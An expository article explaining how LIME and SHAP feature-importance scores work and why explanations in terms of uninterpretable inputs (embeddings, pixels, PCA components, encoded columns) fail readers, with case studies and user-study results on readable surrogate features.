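# Feature-importance explanations for models with uninterpretable inputs, and the use of surrogate features

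## How feature-importance explanations work

A feature-importance explanation is a list of numbers that divides a machine-learning model's prediction among the inputs the model received. Developers use them to debug models, and researchers have proposed them for medicine, lending and detecting discrimination. Two of the most widely used methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), score inputs one by one, so a reader can use the result only if each input means something. Inputs such as age and floor area are meaningful, but a single pixel, or one coordinate of a long vector that another program computed, usually is not. The common remedy is to restate such inputs as quantities people recognise before explaining the prediction.

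Christoph Molnar's *Terminology* describes a machine-learning model as a learned program that turns inputs into predictions. Training sets the program's internal numbers, called parameters, from example data. The data usually form a table in which each row is one case (an apartment, a patient, a loan applicant) and each column is a feature. The model's prediction for a row may be a price, a class or a probability. The raw inputs are the numbers the model receives for that row, whether or not a person can interpret them. A model is a black box if nobody can understand it by looking at its parameters, and neural networks are the standard example. LIME and the general-purpose form of SHAP treat every model as a black box, submitting inputs and recording outputs without examining the model's internals.

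An importance score, or attribution, is the number an explanation assigns to a feature for its contribution to one prediction. In Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values*, a model prices a 50 m² second-floor apartment at €300,000, compared with an average of €310,000 for all apartments. One possible explanation assigns +€30,000 to a nearby park, +€10,000 to the apartment's size, zero to its second-floor location and −€50,000 to a ban on cats. The scores add up to −€10,000, the difference between this prediction and the average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the general form, in which the scores divide up the difference between the prediction and a baseline, which is the model's output for some reference input. The scores describe the model, and concluding that a cat ban lowers the price of real apartments would require assumptions about how the data arose.

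### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. A model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one case, so LIME fits a simple model there and presents that as the explanation. More than 21,000 papers had cited LIME by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

Molnar's chapter *LIME* has a small example. A deep decision tree gives the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 0.99 probability of being spam. LIME begins by making perturbations, which are changed copies of the case. For text, each copy drops some words at random; for a table, LIME draws new values for each column from a normal distribution with that column's mean and standard deviation. It then runs the model on every copy and records the prediction. Next it weights each copy by its closeness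 to the original, which in this example is the share of words the copy keeps:

| Words kept | Predicted probability of spam | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| For, Song, visit, ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Christmas, Song, visit, my, ;) | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| For, visit, my, channel!, ;) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| For, Song, visit, my, channel!, ;) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Christmas, Song, visit, ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |

LIME then fits a sparse linear model to the copies, which is a weighted sum in which most coefficients are zero. For these five rows, the formula 0.17 + 0.82 × (1 if "channel!" is present, otherwise 0) reproduces every prediction exactly. The last step is to read off the coefficients. The sign of a coefficient gives the direction of the feature's influence, and its size gives the strength. Here "channel!" gets a large positive coefficient and the other words get zero.

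Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as an optimisation problem. With their choice of weighted squared error it is

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

- $x$ is the case and $f$ is the model. For a classifier, $f(x)$ is the probability of one chosen class.
- $z$ is a perturbation in the form of raw inputs, which $f$ can run on. $z'$ describes the same perturbation in the variables of the explanation. In the spam example $z$ is a row of word counts and $z'$ a row of ones and zeros.
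- $g$ is the surrogate model, a simple model that imitates $f$ near $x$, and $G$ is the family of candidates. For linear models, $g(z')$ is a constant plus a coefficient times each variable, and the coefficients are the importance scores.
- $\pi_x(z)$ is the closeness weight, $\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ a width. With a small $\sigma$, only copies very like the original count for much.
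- $\Omega(g)$ is the complexity penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for up to $K$ nonzero coefficients and to infinity beyond that, so $K$ is a hard limit on the length of the explanation.
- $\xi(x)$ is the explanation, the $g$ with the lowest total.

The sum is small when the surrogate model's outputs match the real model's outputs on nearby copies. Searching every set of $K$ variables for the best one would take too long, so LIME approximates the search with Lasso, a kind of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. It starts with a penalty heavy enough to make every coefficient zero, lowers it until $K$ variables have nonzero coefficients, and refits those $K$ by weighted least squares. Most of the computing time goes to running the model. On a laptop in 2016, explaining a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest with 5,000 perturbations took under three seconds,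 while explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

LIME's output is a small model, so a reader can use it to predict how the original model will respond to changes in the input. *LIME* (2016), a post that accompanied the method's release, describes a random forest that classifies newsgroup messages as "atheism" or "Christianity". The forest gave one message a 0.57 probability of "atheism", and the surrogate model had coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12 for the words "Host" and "NNTP". Deleting both words should therefore lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and it did. Such predictions hold only for inputs close to the one being explained. How close depends on $\sigma$, and nobody has a good general rule for choosing it.

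### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's scores need not add up to the prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP to provide scores that do. SHAP uses a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley developed in 1953 to divide the payoff of a joint venture among players who contribute unequally. It treats the features of a case as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

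A feature's contribution is hard to define because it depends on which other features are already present. Lundberg and Lee use a made-up sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only fever or only cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, if fever is counted first, it adds 5 and cough then subtracts 3. In the opposite order, cough adds 5 and fever subtracts 3. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over all orders, so each symptom gets (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the two values add up to the patient's score of 2. When Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit in this example, the most common answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with LIME's scores.

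In general, a feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be added:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $p$ features, $S$ is any group of them without feature $j$, $|S|$ is its size, and $v(S)$ is the payoff when only that group takes part. The term in brackets is $j$'s marginal contribution, the change in payoff when it joins the group. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. With two features, this probability is ½ for each group, as in the sickness example. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the whole payoff; players who contribute equally to every group get equal scores; a player who never changes the payoff scores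 zero; and when two games are added together, each player's scores add too.

The formula requires $v(S)$, the prediction when only some features are known. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so SHAP fills in the unknown features with values from other data. To measure the cat ban's contribution when the park and the size are already known, Molnar draws another apartment at random, one on the first floor that allows cats. The model predicts a price of €310,000 for the original apartment with its floor changed to the first, and €320,000 if cats are also allowed. The ban therefore contributed −€10,000 in this draw. Averaging over many draws gives the ban's contribution for this group of known features, and the formula combines the results for all eight groups that the three features other than the ban can form.

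With no features present, every value comes from other cases and the average output is simply the model's average prediction. With all features present, the output is the prediction itself. In any one order the contributions lead step by step from the average to the prediction, so they must add up to the difference, and averaging over orders keeps the total:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{E}[f(X)]+\phi_1+\dots+\phi_p$$

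The baseline is $\mathrm{E}[f(X)]$, the average prediction over the background data. For a linear model, each feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

Computing every $v(S)$ exactly takes $2^p$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey put out of reach beyond about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee found a shortcut that ties SHAP to LIME. They keep LIME's weighted squared error, drop the complexity penalty, and replace the closeness weight with

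$$\pi(z')=\frac{p-1}{\binom{p}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(p-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features a perturbation keeps. The coefficients of the best-fitting linear model are then exactly the Shapley values. This version, Kernel SHAP, estimates them from a sample of perturbations. Its weights are largest for copies that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing, whereas LIME favours only copies close to the original.

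The scores depend on the background data used to fill in absent features. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, $f = x_1x_2$, at the point (1, 1). Replacing absent values with zeros gives each input a score of ½, while replacing them with values from the point (1, 0) gives the first input 0 and the second 1. Both results are correct, because they compare the same prediction with different reference points. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) therefore treats each background dataset as defining its own set of correct Shapley values. Tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out, so it is hard to choose a background dataset on principle.

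A Shapley value is also a poor guide to what would happen if the feature changed. Fever scored +1 in the sickness example, yet curing the fever of a patient who has both symptoms raises the sickness score from 2 to 5. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a model of heart disease in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. Among patients similar to the one they examined, the score for age rose with age, but raising that patient's age and holding everything else fixed lowered the predicted risk. Changing the age also changed the scores of other features. Shapley values are a safe guide to the effect of changing a feature only when the model is additive, that is, a sum of separate functions of single features.

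### Fidelity and intelligibility

Ribeiro and colleagues argued in 2016 that explanations help people only if they are "faithful and intelligible". Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Their method, LIME, is designed to be faithful around one case, because a description that was accurate everywhere would often be as complicated as the model. Intelligibility is whether the intended reader can understand the explanation. A specialist may understand a small Bayesian network, for example, while a layperson needs a short list of weighted features.

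An explanation can have fidelity without intelligibility, or the reverse, and the two need different tests. A computer can measure fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words an explanation should identify, and LIME recovered over 90 per cent of them on average. Testing intelligibility requires people. In another experiment, a newsgroup classifier scored 94 per cent on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Its accuracy was 57.3 per cent on ordinary web pages about atheism and Christianity. A version without many of these words reached 69.0 per cent on those pages, although its held-out score was lower. Crowd workers who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning were good at picking the better classifier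 from the explanations, because they knew that words like "Posting" have nothing to do with atheism or Christianity.

The squared error in LIME's objective measures fidelity, but the penalty $\Omega$ only counts variables, not whether people can understand them. Molnar calls the interpretability of the features "a big assumption". Ribeiro and colleagues note that people may not understand the features a model uses, so the explanation may have to use different variables. The objective therefore includes two descriptions of each perturbation, $z$ for the model and $z'$ for the surrogate model.

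Surrogate features are human-readable variables that appear in an explanation in place of the numbers the model received. The literature also calls them "interpretable representations", "simplified inputs", "semantic latent features" and "the interpretable feature space". In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used them to explain how two classifiers judged the sentence "This is not bad." One classifier took individual words as inputs. The other, a neural network, took a sentence embedding, which is a vector of numbers representing the whole sentence. LIME explained both predictions by scoring individual words. For the network, it gave both "not" and "bad" positive scores, because only the combination made the sentence favourable.

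LIME had to turn every altered list of words back into an embedding before it could run the network. A rule that turns surrogate features $z'$ back into raw inputs $z$ that the model can run on is called an inverse map. Lundberg and Lee write this map as $h_x$, with $z = h_x(z')$. Both LIME and Kernel SHAP have to apply one to every perturbation they make.

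## Why importance scores fail when the inputs mean nothing to people

A reader may learn nothing from an importance score even when it is exactly right. Some inputs have no name, and others have a name but mean nothing individually. Developers alter many inputs to suit the model. There may be too many inputs to take in, or none of them may correspond to what the reader is asking about. This problem can arise even when the model is just a weighted sum of two inputs.

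### A loan model with exact scores that nobody can use

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with the model

$$f = 3u - 2v$$

where $u$ is income and $v$ is debt. Both are standardised, which means that the lender has subtracted the average from each value and divided by the standard deviation. An applicant with $u = 1$ and $v = 2$ has an income one standard deviation above average and a debt two standard deviations above average. The model never receives $u$ and $v$ themselves, however. It receives

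$$x_1=\frac{u+v}{\sqrt2},\qquad x_2=\frac{u-v}{\sqrt2}$$

Inputs like these are common. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of compressing a table, replaces the table's columns with uncorrelated weighted sums of them. For two correlated, standardised columns, it produces this same pair, though the order and signs may differ.

To score the inputs that the model does receive, the formula has to be in terms of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Solving for the original quantities gives $u=(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$, and substituting them gives

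$$f=\frac{3(x_1+x_2)-2(x_1-x_2)}{\sqrt2}=\frac{x_1+5x_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The baseline is an applicant with average income and average debt, for whom all four variables and the output are zero. Since the model is linear and every average is zero, each score is simply the coefficient times the value:

| Variable | Coefficient | Value for this applicant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $1/\sqrt2$ | $3/\sqrt2$ | +1.5 |
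| $x_2$ | $5/\sqrt2$ | $-1/\sqrt2$ | −2.5 |
| Income, $u$ | 3 | 1 | +3 |
| Debt, $v$ | −2 | 2 | −4 |

The scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to the model's output of −1, and so do the scores for income and debt. Both explanations are exact, but the applicant can see only from the income and debt scores that a good income counted in favour of the loan and that a large debt outweighed it. Because the model is additive, the applicant can also work out that paying off one standard deviation of debt would raise the output by 2.

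The scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ offer no such guidance. Since $x_1$ is income plus debt, its score of +1.5 makes debt look helpful. Paying off debt also changes both features. Paying off one standard deviation of debt lowers $x_1$, which subtracts 0.5 from the model's output, and raises $x_2$, which adds 2.5.

Someone who knows the formulas for $x_1$ and $x_2$ can still recover the scores for income and debt. The +1.5 consists of 0.5 from income and 1 from debt, and the −2.5 consists of 2.5 from income and −5 from debt, so regrouping the parts gives +3 for income and −4 for debt. A person who receives only the explanation cannot do this because they do not have the formulas.

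### How inputs become unreadable

Unlike the loan model's inputs, the coordinates of an embedding usually have no short formula, because a neural network learned them in training and nobody assigned them a meaning. In *The power of context* (2026), a random forest classified near-synonyms in Modern Hindi from embeddings, and the SHAP plot could label its features only as vector dimensions. No dimension stood out, and the most important one had SHAP values between −0.10 and +0.06. This shows that the embedding's useful information is spread thinly over many coordinates, but a linguist cannot learn from it which aspects of the context separate one word from the other. Scores for named features of a text are easier to use. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026), a language model generated such features, and the most influential input to a model of Kickstarter projects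 was a rating of the project title's clarity.

Sometimes the lack of names is deliberate. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) describes the most widely used dataset for research on credit-card fraud, which covers 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013. To protect privacy, its publishers released 28 of the 31 columns only as PCA components, named V1 to V28. Apart from the label that marks a payment as fraudulent, only the time and the amount remain readable. An investigator who is told that V7 made a payment look fraudulent has nothing to check. The bank might be able to trace V7 back to facts about the payment, but the anonymisation was meant to stop everyone else from doing so.

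Some inputs mean nothing individually. Anyone can state a pixel's position and colour, but the pixel has no meaning by itself. A dark pixel may be part of an eyebrow in one photograph and part of a curtain in the next. If the photographer moves slightly, the same face falls on different pixels. Similarly, a digital sound recording is a list of air-pressure readings, thousands per second, and no single reading has a pitch or amounts to a word.

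De Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data* that pixel scores are of some use. Displayed as an image, the scores form recognisable patches that show which parts of the picture mattered. They are much less informative about what in those parts mattered. For photographs of banded and woven surfaces, de Mijolla and colleagues found it difficult to judge from pixel scores whether colour, shape or texture had driven the classification. Different scoring methods also produced visibly different maps for the same prediction, and a general user has no way to choose between them.

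Columns in a table often start out readable, but developers then change them because the model requires another format or performs better with one. They standardise numbers and one-hot encode categories, replacing a column such as "ocean proximity" with a separate 0-or-1 column for each possible answer. They also impute missing entries, filling each gap with a substitute such as the column's average. Unless someone reverses these steps, the explanation is in the altered form too.

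*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a model that predicts the median house price on a block in California. An estate agent who asks for an explanation sees a median income of 1.23 and an "ocean_prox_nearbay" of 1.00. Latitude and longitude have separate scores, with one raising the predicted price and the other lowering it. In the readable version, the block is near the bay in San Bruno, its location raises the predicted price, and the median income is $34,231.

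The *Pyreal* study tested both kinds of explanation, readable and unconverted, on 94 people, using SHAP scores throughout. Among participants with no background in property and little in data, 23 described what made the unconverted explanations less useful, and 21 of them had trouble with the features or their scaled values. One asked, "what does -0.58 bedrooms mean?" Experience in the property business did not help much, as 13 of the 19 people from the trade who commented on these explanations had similar trouble. When the features were readable, participants without a property background began to question the model itself. One thought that median income had too much effect on the price. Such comments came up seven times for the readable explanations and once for the unconverted ones.

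One-hot encoding causes another problem, because it splits one fact into several inputs. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, take the example of a medical model with the columns "smoker=yes" and "smoker=no". An explanation may attribute a patient's low risk of lung cancer both to "smoker=no" being 1 and to "smoker=yes" being 0, which is the same reason twice. Or it may give nearly all the credit to "smoker=yes" being 0 and hardly any to "smoker=no" being 1. SHAP's way of filling in absent features can also create impossible inputs. If it keeps the patient's 0 for "smoker=yes" and takes a 0 for "smoker=no" from a smoker in the background data, the model receives an input describing a person who neither smokes nor does not smoke. Credit for race may be divided among many columns, so Hwang and colleagues add up the columns'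 scores to estimate its total effect.

A list of readable inputs can still be too long to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues considered it unreasonable to expect anyone to understand why a model made a prediction if hundreds or thousands of features contributed significantly, even if the person could see every weight. A colour photograph 200 pixels square consists of 120,000 numbers, each of which would have its own score. Showing only the ten largest scores makes a list manageable, but those ten no longer account for the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline. How much they leave out depends on the model. In the Hindi study, the credit was spread fairly evenly over the embedding, so a list of ten would probably have omitted most of it.

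An auditor can look up the importance score for age in a loan model that has an age column, but a face classifier has only pixels as inputs. High scores for the pixels around the eyes could mean that the model relies on age, facial expression or make-up, and adding up the scores in a region does not show which. De Mijolla and colleagues had this problem with a classifier that predicted whether people in celebrity photographs would be labelled attractive. The pixel scores did not show whether it used gender, age or skin tone. *Latent SHAP* (Bitton, Malach and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that pixel scores gave no useful insight into an attractiveness classifier.

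Larger pieces of an image are easier to recognise, but scoring them does not always explain a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No explanation based on which patches are present can account for its predictions, because sepia tone is a property of the whole picture. Object size poses a similar problem. Changing an object's size or shape alters the pixels along its edge, and de Mijolla and colleagues note that pixel scores cannot distinguish the two.

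### Cases from practice

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) draws on five projects in which the researchers introduced machine learning to experts in other fields. In every project, confusion about the features was a major obstacle to using the model. The evidence is mostly interviews, comments and the researchers' own experience, so it shows what confused people better than it shows how often they were confused.

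**Child-welfare screeners.** In a Colorado county, teams of social workers spend five to ten minutes reviewing each report of possible child abuse or neglect before deciding whether the county should investigate. For *Sibyl* (2021), Zytek, Liu and colleagues worked with 19 of these screeners for a year. The county was introducing a Lasso regression with 461 features, including the ages of the child and parents, past reports and court involvement. The model predicted the likelihood that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years, expressed as a risk score from 1 to 20. The screeners wanted to know where each score came from, so the researchers built a tool that listed the features with their SHAP values.

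The model was linear and its hand-chosen features had English descriptions, so it should have been easy to explain. Thirteen screeners tried the tool on realistic cases with simulated data and reported that the list of SHAP values was helpful in 91.8 per cent of their case analyses. But most of the confusion and distrust came from the features. The list originally had more than 400 entries, many with scores at or near zero. The child's age appeared both as a number and as a set of true-or-false age bands, so one band could have a large score while the number had a score near zero. Users had to decode entries such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Some features, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed to them unrelated to abuse.

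One screener noticed that missing dates of birth for two parents had considerably lowered a child's risk score, and could not see how that would protect anyone. The importance score may have described the regression accurately, but it concerned a gap in the county's records, and the screener was trying to judge whether the child was safe.

For *VBridge* (2021), Cheng, Liu and colleagues worked with six clinicians at a children's hospital in China, who had an average of 17 years' experience. The researchers' models predicted whether a child would develop complications after heart surgery. The models received summaries of the vital signs recorded throughout the operation, such as the mean, the standard deviation and the trend (the slope of a straight line through the readings). The researchers showed the clinicians each feature's SHAP value.

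The clinicians knew what counted as high blood pressure, but not what counted as a high standard deviation or trend in blood pressure, and medicine has no established normal ranges for most such summaries. All six asked for reference values and wanted to check the original records behind the features that interested them. One clinician said this check would take 10 to 20 minutes by hand.

The case of a two-month-old patient shows why they wanted the records. The models predicted a high risk of complications, and one contributing feature was a high mean blood lactate level. The clinician needed to know when the lactate had begun to rise, since the timing might reveal the cause. The researchers' tool displayed the original readings, which were normal at the start of surgery, began to climb after 2 p.m. and went above the reference range after 3 p.m. The clinician first suspected the heart-lung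 machine, which took over at 3 p.m., but rejected that idea because the lactate was already high at 3.11 p.m. He then noticed a sudden drop in pulse at around 2.30 p.m. and concluded that an emergency rescue at that time was the likely cause. The importance score for mean lactate was correct, but it could not have led him to this conclusion, because averaging the readings discards their timing.

**Security analysts.** Some malicious programs contain a rule that generates a long list of internet domain names. The attacker has the same rule and registers one of the names. An infected computer tries each name on the list until it reaches the attacker. *The Need for Interpretable Features* describes a model for detecting computers that behave this way. Its inputs were summaries of each computer's activity, such as the number of failed domain lookups and the randomness of the names.

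The analysts found the original logs more useful than a count of failed lookups, even though the count is easy to understand. To confirm an attack, they had to see which domains the suspect computer had tried to reach. The logs were the rawest data in the project, but they were also the most familiar to the analysts. Raw data can therefore be readable, and a plainly worded summary may still leave out what the reader needs.

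Six people experienced in detecting anomalies in satellite signals used a tool that displayed a model's warnings. A program had filled gaps in the signals with imputed values, and the users asked which values were real. A warning about a real measurement calls for a different response from a warning about an imputed value.

### When people need the model's own inputs

For developers, the unconverted inputs may be the right ones to show. *The Need for Interpretable Features* distinguishes developers, who want to understand the model, from people who use it to make decisions, who mostly want to understand the case in front of them. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis to be predicted. A model could score well by using the ID and then fail on new patients. An explanation that listed the model's own columns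 would show that it relied on the ID, while one restricted to symptoms and test results would hide this.

Developers can use importance scores even when nobody can interpret the inputs. *Financial Fraud Detection Using Explainable AI and Stacking Ensemble Methods* (2025) used SHAP to find the most influential of several hundred columns, many with obscured meanings. Selecting columns this way requires only a ranking. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) computed SHAP values for every dimension of an embedding of sensor data and compared the profiles across medical prediction tasks. Tasks with similar profiles draw on similar parts of the embedding, and developers can make this comparison without knowing what any dimension represents.

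The *Pyreal* study found some sign of this difference between audiences. Among participants with no property background, those with little data experience rated the readable explanations more useful than ones using the model's own features (3.06 against 2.40 out of 5). Those with more data experience preferred the model's own features (3.01 against 2.73), but this preference was not strong. In a follow-up, 20 new participants saw both versions side by side. People with more data experience chose the readable version in 61 of 80 comparisons, and the others chose it in 110 of 120.

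Restating a feature can conceal its influence, which gives auditors another reason to ask for the model's own inputs. Hwang and colleagues explained one person's result from an income model that used age in years, and age ranked first in importance, with a score of 0.99. When they grouped age into 12 bands for the explanation, without changing the model, its score fell to 0.37 and it ranked fifth. In a model of public health-insurance coverage, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. About 98 per cent of those explanations still added up to the model's predicted outcome, so an auditor who checked only the totals would have seen little wrong.

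## What makes a surrogate feature readable

The child-welfare screeners' confusion showed that an English name is not enough to make a feature readable. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek and colleagues replace the word "interpretable" with ten properties a feature may have or lack, though they do not consider the list complete. Several examples in the table come from an imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed.

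| Property | A feature has it if | Example | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | its name uses only words and codes the reader knows | "Mother is missing date of birth" | "M_miss_DOB" |
| Human-worded | its wording is what the reader would naturally use | "the child has no siblings" | "the child has siblings: FALSE" |
| Understandable | it is a real-world quantity the reader can reason about | age | the logarithm of humidity |
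| Meaningful | the reader has reason to think it is related to the outcome | horsepower | the car's colour |
| Abstract concept | it combines several columns into an idea familiar in the field | participation in an online course | hours of video watched |
| Trackable | the reader can trace it to its source data | average heart rate, shown with the full recording | an imputed value with no warning |
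| Simulatable | the reader could recompute it from the source data | total miles travelled per year | "yearly miles travelled", which could be a total, an average or a trend |
| Predictive | it correlates with the outcome | horsepower | the car's colour |
| Model-compatible | the model can run on it without an error | "colour is blue", as 0 or 1 | colour, as a word |
| Model-ready | it is in the exact form the model expects from training | standardised horsepower | horsepower in ordinary units |

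Human-worded features are always readable, simulatable features are always trackable, and model-ready features are always model-compatible. Apart from these implications, a feature can have one property without another. A column named "x12" may be predictive and model-ready even though a reader can't tell from the name what it measures. Standardised horsepower has a plain enough name, but few people can reason about a horsepower of −0.4. A feature can also be predictive without being meaningful, like the missing dates of birth that lowered a child's risk score. Restricting a model to meaningful features would avoid such surprises, but it would also keep the model from finding real patterns that nobody expected.

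Different readers need features with different properties. The child-welfare screeners trusted their existing procedure and wanted the model to point out what they had missed, so Zytek and colleagues recommend meaningful, understandable and human-worded features for them. The heart-surgery clinicians wanted to check the original records, so they needed simulatable features.

The labels on the scores need the same care. To a machine-learning developer, a "positive contribution" raises the model's output, but in child welfare a higher output means more danger to a child. Zytek and colleagues therefore avoided "positive" and "negative" in the *Sibyl* tool and wrote "risk factors" and "protective factors", terms the screeners already used.

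### From model inputs to readable features

A forward map is a rule that computes surrogate features from raw inputs. Zytek and colleagues illustrate several such maps with a public dataset. Each row describes a 30-metre square of the Roosevelt National Forest in Colorado, and the model predicts what kind of forest grows there.

The simplest forward maps undo the developers' changes to the data. A standardised elevation of 0.784 becomes 3,179 metres when a program multiplies it by the standard deviation (about 280 metres) and adds the average (about 2,960 metres). If the model received the square root of a quantity, the program squares that value to recover the quantity. Four true-or-false columns, one for each wilderness area in the forest, become a single feature with a value such as "Rawah".

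The importance scores may have to change along with the features, and Zytek and colleagues built rules for this into the *Pyreal* software. Undoing standardisation doesn't change a SHAP score, because the feature carries the same information in other units. A regression coefficient does need converting, so an effect of 28 per standard deviation of elevation might become an effect of 0.1 per metre. To undo one-hot encoding, *Pyreal* adds the scores of the separate columns.

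Adding scores preserves the total, but the result can differ from the Shapley value that the combined feature would get as a single player. For example, if a model multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1, and the baseline is all zeros, each input has a Shapley value of ⅓, so two of them add up to ⅔. If those two count as one player, that player and the remaining input get ½ each. *Pyreal* also lets the explanation method change the whole category at once, with the software one-hot encoding each perturbation just before the model runs. This also keeps impossible rows from reaching the model.

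Other forward maps add knowledge of the subject. Dividing elevation by Colorado's ecological zones, for example, labels a square at 3,179 metres "subalpine" and one at 2,157 metres "foothills". Three bands of equal width would put the first square in a "medium" band, from 2,525 to 3,192 metres, that corresponds to nothing in the landscape. The screeners also drew on such knowledge when they thought in terms of infants, toddlers and teenagers. If categories are too fine for the reader, broader ones may do, such as the eight geological zones that cover every soil type in the forest data.

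Several related features can be combined into one. A square that is 450 metres from water horizontally and 56 metres vertically is √(450² + 56²) ≈ 453 metres away. For the screeners, Zytek and colleagues suggest adding the counts of past reports of physical, sexual and emotional abuse. Combining features shortens an explanation but loses information. A reader cannot recover the two original distances from the total of 453 metres, and adding their importance scores can hide an effect. If the horizontal distance scored +5 and the vertical distance −5, the total would score zero, wrongly suggesting that distance to water had no effect on the prediction.

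An abstract concept also requires an expert to decide which columns belong together and how to combine them. The forest data include an index of how brightly the sun lights each square at 9 a.m., noon and 3 p.m. One square's readings of 156, 231 and 211 add up to 598, and its light level in the example is "high". Another square has a total of 444, and its level is "medium".

Flagging imputed values and linking a feature to its source data give the reader more to check the feature against without changing it.

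### What user studies have measured

Researchers often call features interpretable without testing whether people can interpret them. Zytek and colleagues searched 19 leading conferences and journals for papers from 2015 onwards that mentioned both machine learning and "interpretable features" or an equivalent phrase. They found 106, compared with 13,104 that discussed features in any way. Only 30 of the 106 offered even a brief definition or measure. Seven of those 30 treated features as interpretable if people had chosen or engineered them, or if they resembled features people had chosen. Another 47 used the phrase without elaborating. Two papers warned that readable features can compromise privacy.

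Only one paper measured interpretability with users. Yadav and colleagues gave 35 crowd workers the definition and formula of each feature and asked them to calculate its value on new data. This directly tests whether a feature is simulatable, but it does not establish that the feature is meaningful, since a person can follow a formula without knowing why the result is useful.

In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire that applies to any column in a table. They recruited 1,440 adults in six English-speaking countries, each of whom rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring, including total cholesterol, credit score and a personality score. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "I know what this feature represents". The researchers used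 half the participants to find which statements went together and the other half to check the result.

The statements formed two groups: whether people know what the feature is and how it is measured, and whether they think it belongs in the prediction. Answers to the two groups were correlated (0.48 for numerical features and 0.71 for categories), but a statistical model that treated them as one quantity fitted much worse. This supports the distinction between understandable and meaningful features.

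The questionnaire records how well people think they understand a feature, which may differ from how well they actually understand it. Some of its statements, such as "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome", also measure approval. A mortgage applicant may understand exactly how a postcode affects the decision and still object to its use, so a low rating does not necessarily indicate confusion.

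The ratings can guide the choice of a model's inputs. In a proof of concept, *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) took the ten most informative columns in a dataset and kept the five with the best ratings, but did not test the explanations on users. Later that year, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on users with two public datasets, one for predicting which telecom customers will leave and the other for predicting from a health check whether someone smokes. About 30 people rated each feature.

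For each dataset, the researchers trained one random forest on the five most informative features and another on the five best-rated of the top eight or nine. On the health data, choosing by rating replaced serum creatinine and GTP, a liver enzyme, with age and weight. This made almost no difference to balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which was 75.4 per cent with the most informative features and 75.5 per cent with the better-rated ones. Limiting the explanation to five features did reduce accuracy, since a forest with all 24 features averaged 83.1 per cent.

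The researchers then turned SHAP scores into short written explanations. When 59 people rated these one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, the explanations with better-rated features scored only 1.03 points higher on the telecom data and 0.08 points higher on the health data, and neither difference was statistically significant. Another 60 people saw the two kinds side by side and chose the one they understood better. They chose the explanation with better-rated features in 185 of 300 telecom comparisons and 200 of 300 health comparisons. After adjusting for differences between participants, the estimated probability of choosing it was about 64.5 per cent for the telecom data and 71.5 per cent for the health data.

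The *Pyreal* follow-up also found a clearer preference when people could compare explanations directly. Neither study tested whether people drew more accurate conclusions from the version they preferred. In the study by Rossberg and colleagues, the readable features were also the model's own inputs. Surrogate features may be just as easy to read but misdescribe the model, and this design could not have detected that problem.

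### Experts, correlations and learned encodings

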